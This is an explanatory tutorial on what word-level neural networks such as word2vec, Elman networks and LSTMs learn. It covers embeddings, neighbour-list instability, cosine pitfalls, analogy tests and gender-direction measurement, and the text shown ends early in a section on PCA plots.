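# What word-level neural networks learn about language, and how to see it in their representations

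## Word-level networks and the vectors inside them

A neural network for language turns text into numbers, passes them through layers of adjustable weights and produces a prediction, such as the next word of a sentence or a label for its sentiment. Training adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. A word-level network takes whole words as its smallest units. For each word in a fixed vocabulary, it stores a row of numbers called the word's vector, or word embedding. Researchers study these vectors because, after training on prediction alone, they contain a good deal of information about grammar and meaning.

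### Words, characters and subwords

A word-level network treats "walk" and "walked" as two separate entries in a list, no more alike before training than "walk" and "Tuesday". *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013), the Google paper behind the word2vec software, notes that its models receive no information about the internal structure of words. If training puts "walk" near "walked", the similarity therefore comes from the words around them in the text, not from their spelling.

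A word-level network has a limited vocabulary, and words outside it have no vector. In a follow-up paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues dropped every word that occurred fewer than five times in a billion words of news, which left 692,000 words. Engineers usually replace all unknown words with the same placeholder. Imperial College London's lecture notes *Our language in numbers* point out that this loses information.

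A character-level network avoids the problem by taking in one letter at a time. Its alphabet is short and no word is unknown, but it has to learn where words begin and end. Subword networks fall between the two, splitting text into fragments so that a common word may be one piece and a rare name several. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, fed names of places and historical figures to Pythia, an openly released language model, and found that 97% of them split into more than one piece, with a median of three. Such a name has no row of its own, so the later layers have to build its representation from its pieces.

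### From a word to a row of numbers

Take a vocabulary of five words, in the order *the, cat, dog, sleeps, barks*. The usual input code for a word is a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in that word's position and 0 everywhere else, so "dog" becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The embedding matrix $E$ has one row per word. Here each row has three invented numbers, where a real network would have hundreds:

$$E=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&2\\2&1&0\\4&1&1\\1&3&2\\3&6&6\end{pmatrix}$$

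Multiplying the one-hot vector by $E$ gives 0·0 + 0·2 + 1·4 + 0·1 + 0·3 = 4 for the first coordinate. Computing the other two the same way gives (4, 1, 1), which is the third row of $E$, because every other row is multiplied by zero. Software therefore skips the multiplication and fetches the row. The matrix form also shows what training can change. Of the rows of $E$, an example with "dog" as its input adjusts only the row for "dog".

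One-hot vectors contain no notion of similarity, as any two of them are equally far apart. The rows of $E$ can differ in how close they are, and there are two common ways to measure it. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, which leaves only the angle between them:

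$$u\cdot v=\sum_i u_i v_i,\qquad \cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The dot product and the cosine can disagree about which word is closer. In the toy matrix, "cat" has a dot product of 9 with "dog" and 12 with "barks", so "barks" looks closer. But the vector for "barks" has length 9, against about 4.2 for "dog". The cosine divides out the lengths, and it is 0.95 for "cat" and "dog" but 0.60 for "cat" and "barks".

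A cosine can range from −1 to 1, but a single value is hard to interpret without others to compare it with. The Imperial notes include a table that rates animals by hand for size, cuteness, speed, danger and domestication. The dog is (4, 8, 7, 3, 10) and the shark is (7, 2, 8, 10, 1). Their cosine is 0.61, compared with 0.99 for dog and cat. Even the dog and shark have a fairly high cosine because all the scores are positive, so every animal's vector points into the same corner of the space. The table's columns are named, unlike those of a learned matrix.

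### Skip-gram: predicting the neighbours

Skip-gram is the word2vec model that produces word vectors by guessing nearby words. For each word $w_t$ in a text of $T$ words, it tries to predict its neighbours $N_t$, the words up to $c$ positions away on either side. Training maximises

$$\frac1T\sum_{t}\ \sum_{o\in N_t}\log p(o\mid w_t),\qquad p(o\mid i)=\frac{\exp(v'_o\cdot v_i)}{\sum_{w}\exp(v'_w\cdot v_i)}$$

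With $c=1$, the sentence "the dog barks" yields the training pairs (dog, the) and (dog, barks) for "dog". Every word has two vectors, $v$ for when it is the given word and $v'$ for when it is the word to predict. After training, people normally keep $v$, the word's row in the input matrix. The fraction on the right is a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to one.

Its denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, and Mikolov and his co-authors put that at 100,000 to 10 million terms. They replaced it with a cheaper task called negative sampling, in which the model learns to tell a true neighbour $o$ from $k$ words drawn at random from a noise distribution $P_n$:

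$$\log\sigma(v'_o\cdot v_i)+\sum_{n=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}_{w_n\sim P_n}\big[\log\sigma(-v'_{w_n}\cdot v_i)\big],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

"Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality" reports that 5 to 20 noise words are useful on small datasets, and that as few as 2 to 5 are enough on large ones. Its method also randomly drops many occurrences of the most common words, because nearly every word occurs near "the" and the network learns little from such pairs. With the typical setting, the paper's formula removes about 97% of the occurrences of a word that makes up 1% of a text.

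The derivative of this objective shows why words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. For a true pair, a training step moves $v_i$ in the direction of $v'_o$ by an amount proportional to $1-\sigma(v'_o\cdot v_i)$, so the step shrinks as the model's score for the pair rises. If "cat" and "dog" both appear beside "fed", "sleeps" and "vet", thousands of small steps push their vectors towards the same few output vectors, and so towards each other, even if the two words never appear in the same sentence.

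Linguists had proposed the underlying idea, the distributional hypothesis, long before. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Zellig Harris in 1954. The hypothesis holds that the meaning structure of a language can be recovered from the statistics of which words occur together. This means that words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. "Similar" is a loose term here, because the vectors directly reflect similarity of use. The vector for "France" is close to the one for "Italy", though the words aren't synonyms. For word2vec, the link to co-occurrence counts is precise enough to write as a formula, using pointwise mutual information.

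### Networks with a memory

Skip-gram ignores order: a neighbour two places to the left counts the same as one two places to the right. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, described a network for which order matters, the simple recurrent network. After each step it copies the values of its hidden units into a set of context units, and these serve as extra input at the next step. In symbols, with $x_t$ the one-hot input and $h_t$ the hidden state,

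$$h_t=\sigma(x_tW+h_{t-1}U+b),\qquad y_t=\text{softmax}(h_tW_{\text{out}})$$

where $y_t$ gives a probability for each possible next word. (The softmax is the form that language models use; Elman's first experiments had simpler outputs.) With one-hot input the rows of $W$ are the word vectors. Everything the network retains of the earlier words has to pass through $h_{t-1}$. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, who studied the same design, stressed that its learning procedure is "completely local in time". Later practice more often sends the error signal back through the earlier steps as well, a method called backpropagation through time.

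One of Elman's experiments shows the network using its memory on a task much simpler than language. He built a stream of 3,000 bits in groups of three. The first two bits in each group were random, and the third was 1 if they differed and 0 if they matched. The network saw one bit at a time and had to predict the next. Only every third bit was predictable, and predicting it required remembering the bit before the current one, because the input contained only the current bit. After 600 passes through the stream, the error dropped only at those predictable bits. Although Elman had not specified these roles, one of the two hidden units had become strongly active during runs of identical bits, and the other when the bits alternated.

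A simple recurrent network rewrites its whole hidden state at every word, so traces of early words tend to fade. The LSTM (long short-term memory) adds a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and controls access to it with gates. Mueller (2026), in *Neural Sequence Modeling Part 2*, defines a gate as "a learned mechanism for filtering or transmitting information". In practice it is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies another list coordinate by coordinate, written ⊙. With $e_t$ the word vector of the current word:

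$$\begin{aligned}
f_t&=\sigma(e_tW_f+h_{t-1}U_f+b_f) &&\text{forget gate}\\
i_t&=\sigma(e_tW_i+h_{t-1}U_i+b_i) &&\text{input gate}\\
o_t&=\sigma(e_tW_o+h_{t-1}U_o+b_o) &&\text{output gate}\\
g_t&=\tanh(e_tW_g+h_{t-1}U_g+b_g) &&\text{candidate content}\\
c_t&=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t &&\text{new cell state}\\
h_t&=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t) &&\text{new hidden state}
\end{aligned}$$

The lecture slides of Smith (2026), in *Natural Language Processing*, describe the steps as forgetting some of the past context, extracting information from the hidden state and the current input, then selecting what to add. For example, if one coordinate of the cell holds 0.8, with the forget gate at 0.95, the input gate at 0.1 and the candidate at −0.5, its new value is 0.95·0.8 + 0.1·(−0.5) = 0.71, close to the old one. If the output gate is at 0.2, the corresponding hidden-state value is only 0.2·tanh(0.71), about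 0.12. So an LSTM can hold a value in its cell while hardly any of it appears in the hidden state, and someone who records only hidden states may miss it. The forget gate also sets how long a value lasts. With the gate at 0.95 for each word, a little over a third of the value remains after twenty words, compared with about a millionth at 0.5.

The same network can serve different tasks. For language modelling, a softmax over the vocabulary follows each hidden state. For sentiment analysis, a small classifier takes the last hidden state and outputs "positive" or "negative".

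### What training rewards and what the vectors encode

Training minimizes a loss, which in each of these networks measures one narrow kind of error. Skip-gram is penalized for failing to predict a nearby word, a language model for failing to predict the next word, and a sentiment network for predicting the wrong label. None of these losses refers to nouns, plurals or gender. When "queen" is the right answer, the loss treats it as a numbered entry in a list. So if the vectors turn out to separate nouns from verbs, as Elman's hidden states did when he clustered them, that is a discovery about what the network picked up from text. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) contrasts such networks with older systems, where finding grammatical categories would not be a discovery because engineers supplied them by hand as input features.

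How the input is encoded matters to this argument. In another experiment, Elman trained a network on letter sequences in which each consonant determined the vowels after it. The network could not predict which consonant would come next, but it did predict that *some* consonant was due. However, Elman had written each letter as six bits, one of which meant "consonant", so the category was already in both the input and the target. One-hot word vectors contain no such category information. The regularities among countries and capitals reported in the two word2vec papers are stronger evidence of learning, because the training included no information about what a capital is. Karkada and colleagues likewise point out that nothing in the word2vec objective explicitly promotes its best-known ability, completing analogies by adding and subtracting vectors.

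The training task still affects what a network's vectors encode. A network that only sorts film reviews into good and bad gains little from keeping "actor" apart from "director", so its vectors may blur the two even if text contains enough information to distinguish them. Belinkov and Glass also warn that a network does not necessarily use the information an analyst can extract from it.

### Objects to inspect

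The easiest thing to extract is a word vector, which is a row of the embedding matrix. It is static, meaning it is the same in every sentence. In Barenholtz's example, "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit", so it is equally close to "ache" in both. But Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, cites evidence that a static vector is often roughly a sum of vectors for the word's senses, which further modelling can sometimes separate.

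Getting hidden states requires running the network. If the network has 640 hidden units, recording $h_t$ after each word of a twelve-word sentence gives a table of 12 rows and 640 columns. Each row is a contextual vector because it depends on the sentence so far. In a network that runs from left to right, the vector doesn't depend on later words, so the hidden state just after "a sharp" is the same whether "pain" or "suit" comes next. A bidirectional network adds a second pass from right to left to include the later words.

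A single unit is one column of that table, and its value at a given word is its activation. Whether a unit is worth studying by itself depends on the architecture. The skip-gram loss depends only on dot products, so rotating all the vectors together changes neither the loss nor any cosine. Karkada and colleagues say the embedding space of their closely related model has no privileged set of coordinates. A meaning found in coordinate 17 of a word2vec vector is therefore probably an accident of that training run. LSTM gates, however, multiply coordinate by coordinate, so a rotation would generally break the computation. This makes it more plausible that individual LSTM units have distinct roles, though those roles may not match any concept we have a name for.

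### Word-level models in 2026

The leading language systems of 2026 are subword transformers, networks in which each position draws on the others through attention. Word-level models are still taught and used in research. The January 2026 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, has a chapter on recurrent networks and LSTMs. Karkada and colleagues chose word2vec as a "minimal setting" for studying how representations form, because they could solve the course of training by hand for a close approximation of it, which no one can do for a large transformer. Plisiecki recommends static vectors to social scientists who want to measure meaning, partly because using whole words as units reduces noise from things like odd subword splits, capitals and punctuation.

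Static vectors can also help test claims about much larger models. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) compares the similarities among words inside large models with those in Word2Vec and GloVe, another set of static vectors. The comparison uses tables of similarities, so the vectors can have different numbers of dimensions. Barenholtz goes further and reruns published analyses of large models with averaged static vectors in place of the models' activations. The static vectors' results then provide a baseline for how much fixed word associations can achieve without any processing of the sentence.

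## Comparing word vectors by neighbours, analogies and directions

The simplest way to examine a set of word vectors is to list the words closest to a given word. If the list for "dog" starts with "puppy" and "cat", the vectors evidently encode something about animals. These lists are quick to produce and look convincing, but they partly reflect the analyst's settings, how common each word is, or the random numbers used to start training.

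### Listing a word's neighbours

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Choose which of skip-gram's two sets of vectors to compare, the input vectors $v$ or the output vectors $v'$.
2. Centre them, by subtracting the average vector of the whole vocabulary from each one.
3. Divide each vector by its length, so that a dot product equals a cosine.
4. Take the dot product of the chosen word with every other word and keep the ten highest.
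5. Retrain with a new random seed and on a resampled copy of the text, and repeat.

Step 1 usually compares input vectors with each other, which tests whether two words appear in similar contexts, as "cat" and "dog" do. Comparing an input vector with an output vector instead tests whether the words appear beside each other, as "dog" and "barks" do.

Searching input and output vectors together gives odd results. Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, trained 50-dimensional vectors on Wikipedia text and found that the input vectors crowded into a narrow cone, while the output vectors pointed roughly the opposite way. They trace this to the noise words. At the start of training, the model gives true and false neighbours about the same probability, so with five noise words per true neighbour, input and output vectors are pushed apart five times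 as strongly as they are pulled together. GloVe's vectors don't split this way, and its two vectors for a word are close to being noisy copies of each other, so its software can sensibly average them.

Centring can change cosines considerably. In the five-word toy matrix used earlier, the cosine is 0.95 for "cat" and "dog" and 0.60 for "dog" and "barks". Subtracting the average row, (2, 2, 2.2), lowers these to 0.59 and −0.46. "Cat" and "dog" are still the more similar pair, but "dog" and "barks" have gone from fairly similar to dissimilar. The effect also occurs in real vocabularies, though it is smaller there.

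### Lists that change from run to run

People tend to skip step 5. In *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018) measured what is lost by skipping it. They defined a word's stability as the percentage of its ten nearest neighbours that two sets of vectors share. They trained word2vec three times on arts coverage from the *New York Times*, changing only the random initialisation. For "international", the first and second models shared four neighbours, the first and third shared three, and the second and third shared five, giving an average stability of 40%. Only "metropolitan" and "national" appeared in all three lists.

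The choice of text matters as well as the seed. Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, treated a corpus as a sample of what its authors might have written. They drew bootstrap samples, which means picking documents at random with replacement until the new corpus has as many documents as the old one. Some documents then appear twice and others not at all. Here are the five nearest neighbours of "pregnancy" in three of their skip-gram models, all from bootstrap samples of the same US appeals court's opinions:

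| Run 1 | Run 5 | Run 7 |
|---|---|---|
| viability | trimester | abdomen |
| pregnancies | surgery | tenure |
| abortion | incarceration | stepfather |
| abortions | visit | wife |
| fetus | arrival | groin |

A researcher with only the first model might write that the judges associate pregnancy with abortion law, while someone with only the fifth might write about prisons. The full ten-word lists for runs 1 and 7 share no words.

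Antoniak and Mimno trained 50 models for each combination of four algorithms, six corpora and three ways of presenting the documents. Shuffling the documents added little variation beyond that of the algorithm itself, but resampling them consistently added more. The variation was greater with small corpora and long documents. A long court opinion can contain nearly all the occurrences of a rare name, so how often the name appears in a sample largely depends on whether that opinion is included. They recommend averaging the cosines over many bootstrap samples and reporting the spread. In the notes to their conference talk, they say about 20 samples are needed.

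Wendlandt and colleagues studied which words are unstable by fitting a regression to 2,521 words across seven collections of text and three algorithms. Numerals were the most stable, with an average overlap of 47%, while most other parts of speech fell between 25% and 31%. These averages include comparisons between different corpora and different algorithms, so they are lower than a change of seed alone would produce. Pairs of models trained on text from the same subject area agreed more than pairs from different ones, and GloVe was more stable than word2vec. Leaving out the features for the order of the training text lowers the share of variance explained only from 0.301 to 0.291, although Wendlandt and colleagues describe order as important. The full model explains less than a third of the variance, so much of what makes a word unstable remains unknown.

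More recently, *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) found much the same when it compared ten word2vec models pair by pair. Between 38% and 50% of a word's neighbours differed, with most of the variation among the first 20, which are the ones people read. Larger vectors can make neighbours more stable, but *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which this stability often levelled off at around 300 dimensions.

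Vectors with unstable neighbours can still be useful as input to another network. When Wendlandt and colleagues used word2vec vectors in an LSTM that labels parts of speech, it reached 95.5% accuracy if training could adjust the vectors and 85.0% if they stayed fixed. Training moved the vectors of unstable words further than those of stable words, apparently correcting some of the effects of instability. Instability is mainly a problem for people who draw conclusions from the neighbour lists themselves.

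Noise in neighbour lists is a particular problem when comparing two groups of writers. Suppose five of the ten nearest neighbours of "justice" are the same in American and European text. The other five could differ because of culture or ordinary noise. To separate the two, *Variation and Instability in Dialect-Based Embedding Spaces* (2023) also measures the overlap between sets of vectors from the same dialect. The overlap was higher within a dialect than between dialects, so part of the difference between dialects was real.

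### The shared direction and word frequency

Even a perfectly reproducible cosine can be too high. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, examined several published sets of vectors and found that the average vector was never zero. Its length ranged from about a sixth to a half of the length of a typical word vector. Write each word's vector as $v=\mu+\tilde v$, where $\mu$ is the average. For two unrelated words the $\tilde v$ parts contribute nothing on average, which leaves

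$$\cos(u,v)\approx\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

Mu and Viswanath list an average length of 2.04 for the word2vec vectors trained on Google News, and a length of 0.69 for their mean vector. By this rough formula, two random words should have a cosine near 0.11. For a skip-gram model trained on Wikipedia, where the average length is 2.32 and the mean vector has length 1.25, the expected cosine is 0.29. A cosine of 0.3 would therefore be some evidence that two words are related in the Google News vectors, but almost none in the Wikipedia vectors.

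After centring the vectors by subtracting $\mu$, they use PCA to find the directions in which the vectors vary most, and delete the strongest few. As a rule of thumb, they delete one for every hundred dimensions. PCA is normally used to keep the strong directions and drop the weak ones, but deleting the strongest works here because the top two largely track how common a word is.

The benefits are uneven. With the Google News vectors, clustering put 82% of words in the right category on one set of concepts, up from 72%, while GloVe's score on the same set stayed at 87%. The paper claims gains on all seven word-similarity datasets, but its figures show GloVe's score falling from 77.0 to 74.4 on the oldest. Mimno and Thompson, who only subtracted the mean, saw one similarity score fall slightly and another rise. Centring makes a cosine easier to interpret but does not reliably improve the ranking.

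Common words can have similar vectors even when their contexts carry no information about meaning. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* by training on Wikipedia with all its words shuffled into random order. Each word kept its frequency but lost any meaningful context, so every pair should have come out equally similar. Instead, words with more than about 10,000 occurrences were highly similar to one another in skip-gram, GloVe and FastText (a relative of word2vec that also uses pieces of words). The effect appeared in all 78 combinations of settings they tried. It also appeared when they replaced the cosine with a measure based on straight-line distance, so the cosine doesn't cause it.

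Frequency affects stability much less. Wendlandt and colleagues could drop it from their regression without losing any explained variance. It seems to affect the level of the cosines far more than which neighbours a word keeps when the model is retrained.

### How arbitrary is the cosine?

There is a more basic objection, which applies even with unlimited text and no noise. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear models that approximate a table of data $X$ by $XAB^\top$, where the rows of $B$ are the vectors for the items. The predictions depend only on the product $AB^\top$. Take any diagonal matrix $D$, which stretches some coordinates and shrinks others, and

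$$AB^\top=(AD)(BD^{-1})^\top$$

The model makes exactly the same predictions after the change, but the angles between the rows of $B$ are different. Two items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Shrinking the second coordinate to a tenth moves them to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with a cosine of 0.98. Shrinking the first coordinate instead gives a cosine of −0.98. If the other matrix is rescaled to compensate, all three versions fit the data equally well.

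Whether this happens depends on how training penalizes large numbers. If the penalty applies to the product $AB^\top$, any $D$ is allowed. In the extreme case where the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, Steck and colleagues give a solution in which the cosine between any two different items is zero. If the penalty applies to the two matrices separately, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't change cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the cosines from this solution are the best measure of meaning.

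Skip-gram's loss, as written earlier, also depends only on dot products between input and output vectors, so in principle it has the same freedom. But the training procedure probably removes most of it, because both sets of vectors start small and receive matching updates, so nothing pushes one set to stretch while the other shrinks. This fits Mimno and Thompson's finding that the overall shape of the vectors was indistinguishable across ten different initialisations. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, but their proof covers only linear models.

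*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) extends the argument from stretching to any invertible linear change of coordinates, and recommends quantities that such a change does not affect. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) uses the similarity of measurements to test how much information the cosine misses in current text-embedding models. It compares the plain cosine with a small linear model that can weight each coordinate separately. For one embedding model, rank agreement with the correct ordering rose from 35.7 with the cosine to 48.1 with the linear model, where 100 is perfect, but the average over all embedding models rose only from 33.4 to 36.4. The cosine's equal weighting therefore misses some information, though for most models changing the weights would not help much.

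### One vector for several senses

A static vector represents all of a word's meanings at once. Suppose "seal" means the animal in three quarters of its uses and a wax seal in the rest, and that the two senses, as separate words, would have perpendicular vectors $a$ and $b$ of length 1. If the learned vector is roughly the weighted sum $0.75a+0.25b$, its cosine is 0.95 with the animal sense and 0.32 with the wax one. Dozens of sea creatures will rank above "wax" and "stamp", and the ten nearest neighbours may include nothing related to the second meaning, though sparse methods can sometimes recover it.

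Contextual vectors avoid merging a word's senses because each occurrence of the word gets its own vector. To find the senses, one can collect sentences containing the word, run the network on each, record the vector at that word and cluster the vectors. *Visually Analyzing Contextualized Embeddings* (Berger, 2020) did this for every word at once with BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. It sorted the vectors from a text into 50 clusters and computed, for each word, the share of its occurrences in each cluster. A word with all its occurrences in one cluster behaves as if it had a single meaning. In a book about Scottish cathedrals, "master" could fall into different clusters depending on whether it was a noun or described another noun. But with only 50 clusters for a whole vocabulary, the divisions often follow parts of speech, and two noun senses of "seal" could easily end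 up in the same cluster.

Frequency distorts cosine here too, but in the opposite direction. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) fitted a regression to 2,710 pairs of uses in which the word had the same meaning both times. Each doubling of the word's frequency lowered the expected cosine by about 0.01, which adds up to 0.1 for a word a thousand times more common. A rule that treats any cosine below 0.8 as a different sense would therefore assign common words senses they don't have.

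### The analogy test

Neighbour lists show that words are close but not how they differ. The analogy test was meant to show that a difference, such as the one between "man" and "woman", is the same wherever it occurs. For "man is to king as woman is to what?", the rule computes king − man + woman and searches for the closest word:

$$\hat w=\arg\max_{w\,\notin\,\{\text{king, man, woman}\}}\cos\big(w,\;v_{\text{king}}-v_{\text{man}}+v_{\text{woman}}\big)$$

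The answer counts only if it is exactly "queen". The standard test set comes from the first word2vec paper, by Mikolov and colleagues in 2013. It has 8,869 questions about facts and meanings, like capitals and countries, and 10,675 about grammar, like singulars and plurals, for a total of 19,544. When both models used 640-dimensional vectors and were trained on the same text, skip-gram answered 55% of the meaning questions and 59% of the grammar questions, while a recurrent language model answered 9% and 36%. A larger skip-gram model trained on six billion words reached about 66% and 65%. Random guessing would score practically zero because the vocabulary is so large.

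The small print under the "arg max" matters a great deal, however. The search leaves out the three words in the question. Here is an invented example in two dimensions:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| man | (1, 1) |
| woman | (1, 0.4) |
| king | (5, 1) |
| queen | (5, −1) |

The sum king − man + woman is (5, 0.4). That point is 0.6 from "king" and 1.4 from "queen", so the nearest word is "king". The step from "man" to "woman" is less than a third as long as the step from "king" to "queen". But the rule excludes "king", so the model returns the next nearest word, "queen", and its answer is scored as correct.

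A little algebra shows how common this must be. If all the vectors have length 1, the search ranks each candidate $w$ by

$$\cos(w,\text{king})-\cos(w,\text{man})+\cos(w,\text{woman})$$

For "king" itself, the first term is 1, the maximum. If "king" and "queen" have a cosine of 0.65, the first term is 0.35 lower for "queen", and the differences involving "man" and "woman" are often too small to offset this. Once "king" is excluded as an answer, the first term favours the nearest neighbours of "king", which include "queen" regardless of what "man" and "woman" contribute.

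Linzen (2016), in *Issues in Evaluating Semantic Spaces Using Word Analogies*, found that accuracy fell steeply when he allowed the input words as answers. He also proposed a simple baseline that ignores "man" and "woman" and returns the nearest neighbour of "king". It did well on some kinds of question, including plurals, without using the analogy. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found that the analogy method succeeds mainly when the right answer is already close to the words in the question. It therefore works better for pairs like "cat" and "cats" than for words that rarely share a context.

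Excluding the question's words from the possible answers has had consequences outside research, because people have used analogies to demonstrate prejudice in word vectors. In *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020) looked at examples such as "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse". The software could not return "doctor" because that word was in the question. When they lifted the restriction, it returned "doctor". The vectors may still carry a stereotype, but this example can't establish that, because the rule excludes the unprejudiced answer.

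The parallel structure is at least partly real, although critics sometimes conclude that it is an illusion. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, ran the same 19,544 questions on vectors they built from Wikipedia's co-occurrence counts. Their scoring rule, as written, searches the entire vocabulary for the closest word, including the input words. Accuracy still rose with the number of dimensions before levelling off, and the logarithm of the counts worked better than the raw ratios. Their theory of co-occurrence predicts this regular pattern, which chance closeness between "king" and "queen" wouldn't explain.

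### Building a direction from word pairs

An analogy uses one pair of words to define a difference. Averaging the differences from several pairs, such as she − he, woman − man and daughter − son, gives a steadier estimate. This average, scaled to length 1, is called a direction, $g$. The dot product of a word's vector with $g$ gives the word a score, which is positive towards the female end and negative towards the male end.

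Gender is the best-studied case. In *Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) took ten such pairs from the Google News vectors and ran PCA on them instead of averaging. One component accounted for much more of the variation than any other, which is evidence that the pairs share a direction. Occupations spread out along this direction in ways that matched people's stereotypes, with "homemaker" towards the female end.

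They wanted to remove the pattern before other software used the vectors. For a word that ought to be neutral, they subtracted its component along $g$:

$$w'=w-(w\cdot g)\,g$$

They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that both words were equally far from every gender-neutral word. Words that are gendered by definition kept their gender. Crowd workers judged 19% of the vectors' analogies to be stereotyped before these changes and 6% after them.

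Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the pattern remained after treatment. They took the 500 words with the strongest male scores and the 500 with the strongest female scores in the original vectors, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the treated vectors for those words into two groups. The groups matched the original male and female sets for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before treatment.

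Three invented vectors show how this can happen. The first coordinate is the gender direction, and the vectors are "nurse" at (0.6, 0.8, 0), "receptionist" at (0.5, 0.8, 0.3) and "engineer" at (−0.6, 0, 0.8). Removal sets the first coordinate to zero for all three, so their gender scores are all zero. But the cosine between "nurse" and "receptionist" is still 0.94, while the cosine between "nurse" and "engineer" is 0. Words that stereotypes group together also share many other contexts, which are reflected in the other coordinates.

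The removal didn't make the words neutral, because a program could still work out most of the old labels from what remained. Some of the surviving groups may just be topics, since nurses and receptionists have things in common besides gender. A cluster also doesn't prove that a hiring program would treat anyone unfairly.

Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) responded in *Null It Out* with a method that removes many directions, where Bolukbasi and colleagues removed one. The method trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction it uses, and repeats this until no linear classifier does better than guessing. A small nonlinear network could still recover gender well above chance, so whether gender has been removed depends on the kind of classifier used to look for it.

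Other researchers don't want to remove the pattern at all. Social scientists use gender scores as evidence about the people who wrote the text, and for them the score has to be accurate. A common version is

$$\text{bias}(w)=\cos(w,\text{she})-\cos(w,\text{he})$$

With vectors of length 1 this equals $w\cdot(v_{\text{she}}-v_{\text{he}})$, so it measures a word along a direction built from a single pair, and it has the same frequency problem. Valentini and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia, which has roughly 12 million occurrences of "he" and 3.5 million of "she", by randomly deleting sentences that contained "he" until only 10,000 occurrences were left. They did this in stages. Random deletions shouldn't have changed which words "he" tends to go with, but the GloVe scores changed drastically. Once "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", while "lioness"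 scored as male. In FastText every word ended up scoring as female. Skip-gram was less affected, with changes mainly among common words.

*The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) applies the shuffled-text control to gender scores. With skip-gram and GloVe, more common words scored as more male on average, even though shuffling had removed their real context. A score based on PMI, which compares how often a word occurs near "she" and near "he" with what chance would give, showed no clear dependence on frequency. This is a good reason to use word counts instead of vectors when the goal is only to measure a corpus.

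### Checks before believing a result

Comparison with random word pairs is the easiest check, and it works for all three kinds of claim. To test a neighbour claim, one can draw several hundred random pairs whose frequencies match those of the two words in question and see where the observed cosine falls among theirs. A cosine higher than 99% of theirs supports the claim, but a value of 0.4 alone does not, because of the effects of shared directions and common words described above. The frequencies need to match because a pair of common words would easily have a higher cosine than pairs drawn from the whole vocabulary.

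For analogies such as king − man + woman = queen, it helps to report the score with the input words allowed as answers, the usual score with them excluded, and the score for returning the nearest neighbour of "king". It also helps to scramble the pairs. If king − table + Tuesday also gives "queen", the original result does not depend on gender.

Directions are the easiest of the three to misinterpret, because people are good at finding a theme in the ten words at either end of any direction. In 300 dimensions, a word vector of length 1 has a typical score of about $1/\sqrt{300}$, or 0.06, on a random direction. If the vectors were spread evenly, around 4,000 words in a vocabulary of 50,000 would score beyond ±0.1 on such a direction. Real vectors aren't spread evenly, so it is fairer to compare against directions built from random word pairs of similar frequency. A gender direction should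 be much better than these at separating gendered word pairs that weren't used to build it.

The new pairs are essential. Quigley (2026), in *Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations*, proves that if the vectors of a set of words are linearly independent, a linear formula can reproduce any labelling of those words exactly, even an arbitrary one. In a 300-dimensional space, this can hold for at most 300 words. With more words than dimensions, the guarantee no longer applies, and Quigley found no property that a linear formula could reproduce exactly from pretrained GloVe and word2vec vectors. For most properties, though, there was still a direction and a cut-off that sorted every word correctly. Finding a direction that sorts a given list of words is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned the property. A stronger test is whether the same direction also sorts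 words left off the list.

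## Drawing word vectors in two dimensions

Researchers often flatten 300-dimensional word vectors into a two-dimensional scatter plot so that people can look at them. Some distortion is unavoidable because at most three points on a flat page can all be the same distance from one another, while 301 can in a 300-dimensional space. Each drawing method loses different information, so whether a gap or cluster in the plot reflects something about the network depends on the method.

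### PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) draws the vectors on the plane where they are most spread out:

1. Subtract the average vector from every word's vector, giving $x_1,\dots,x_n$.
2. Find the direction $u_1$, of length 1, along which the variance $\frac1n\sum_i(u_1\cdot x_i)^2$ is largest.
3. Find the direction $u_2$, perpendicular to $u_1$, with the largest remaining variance.
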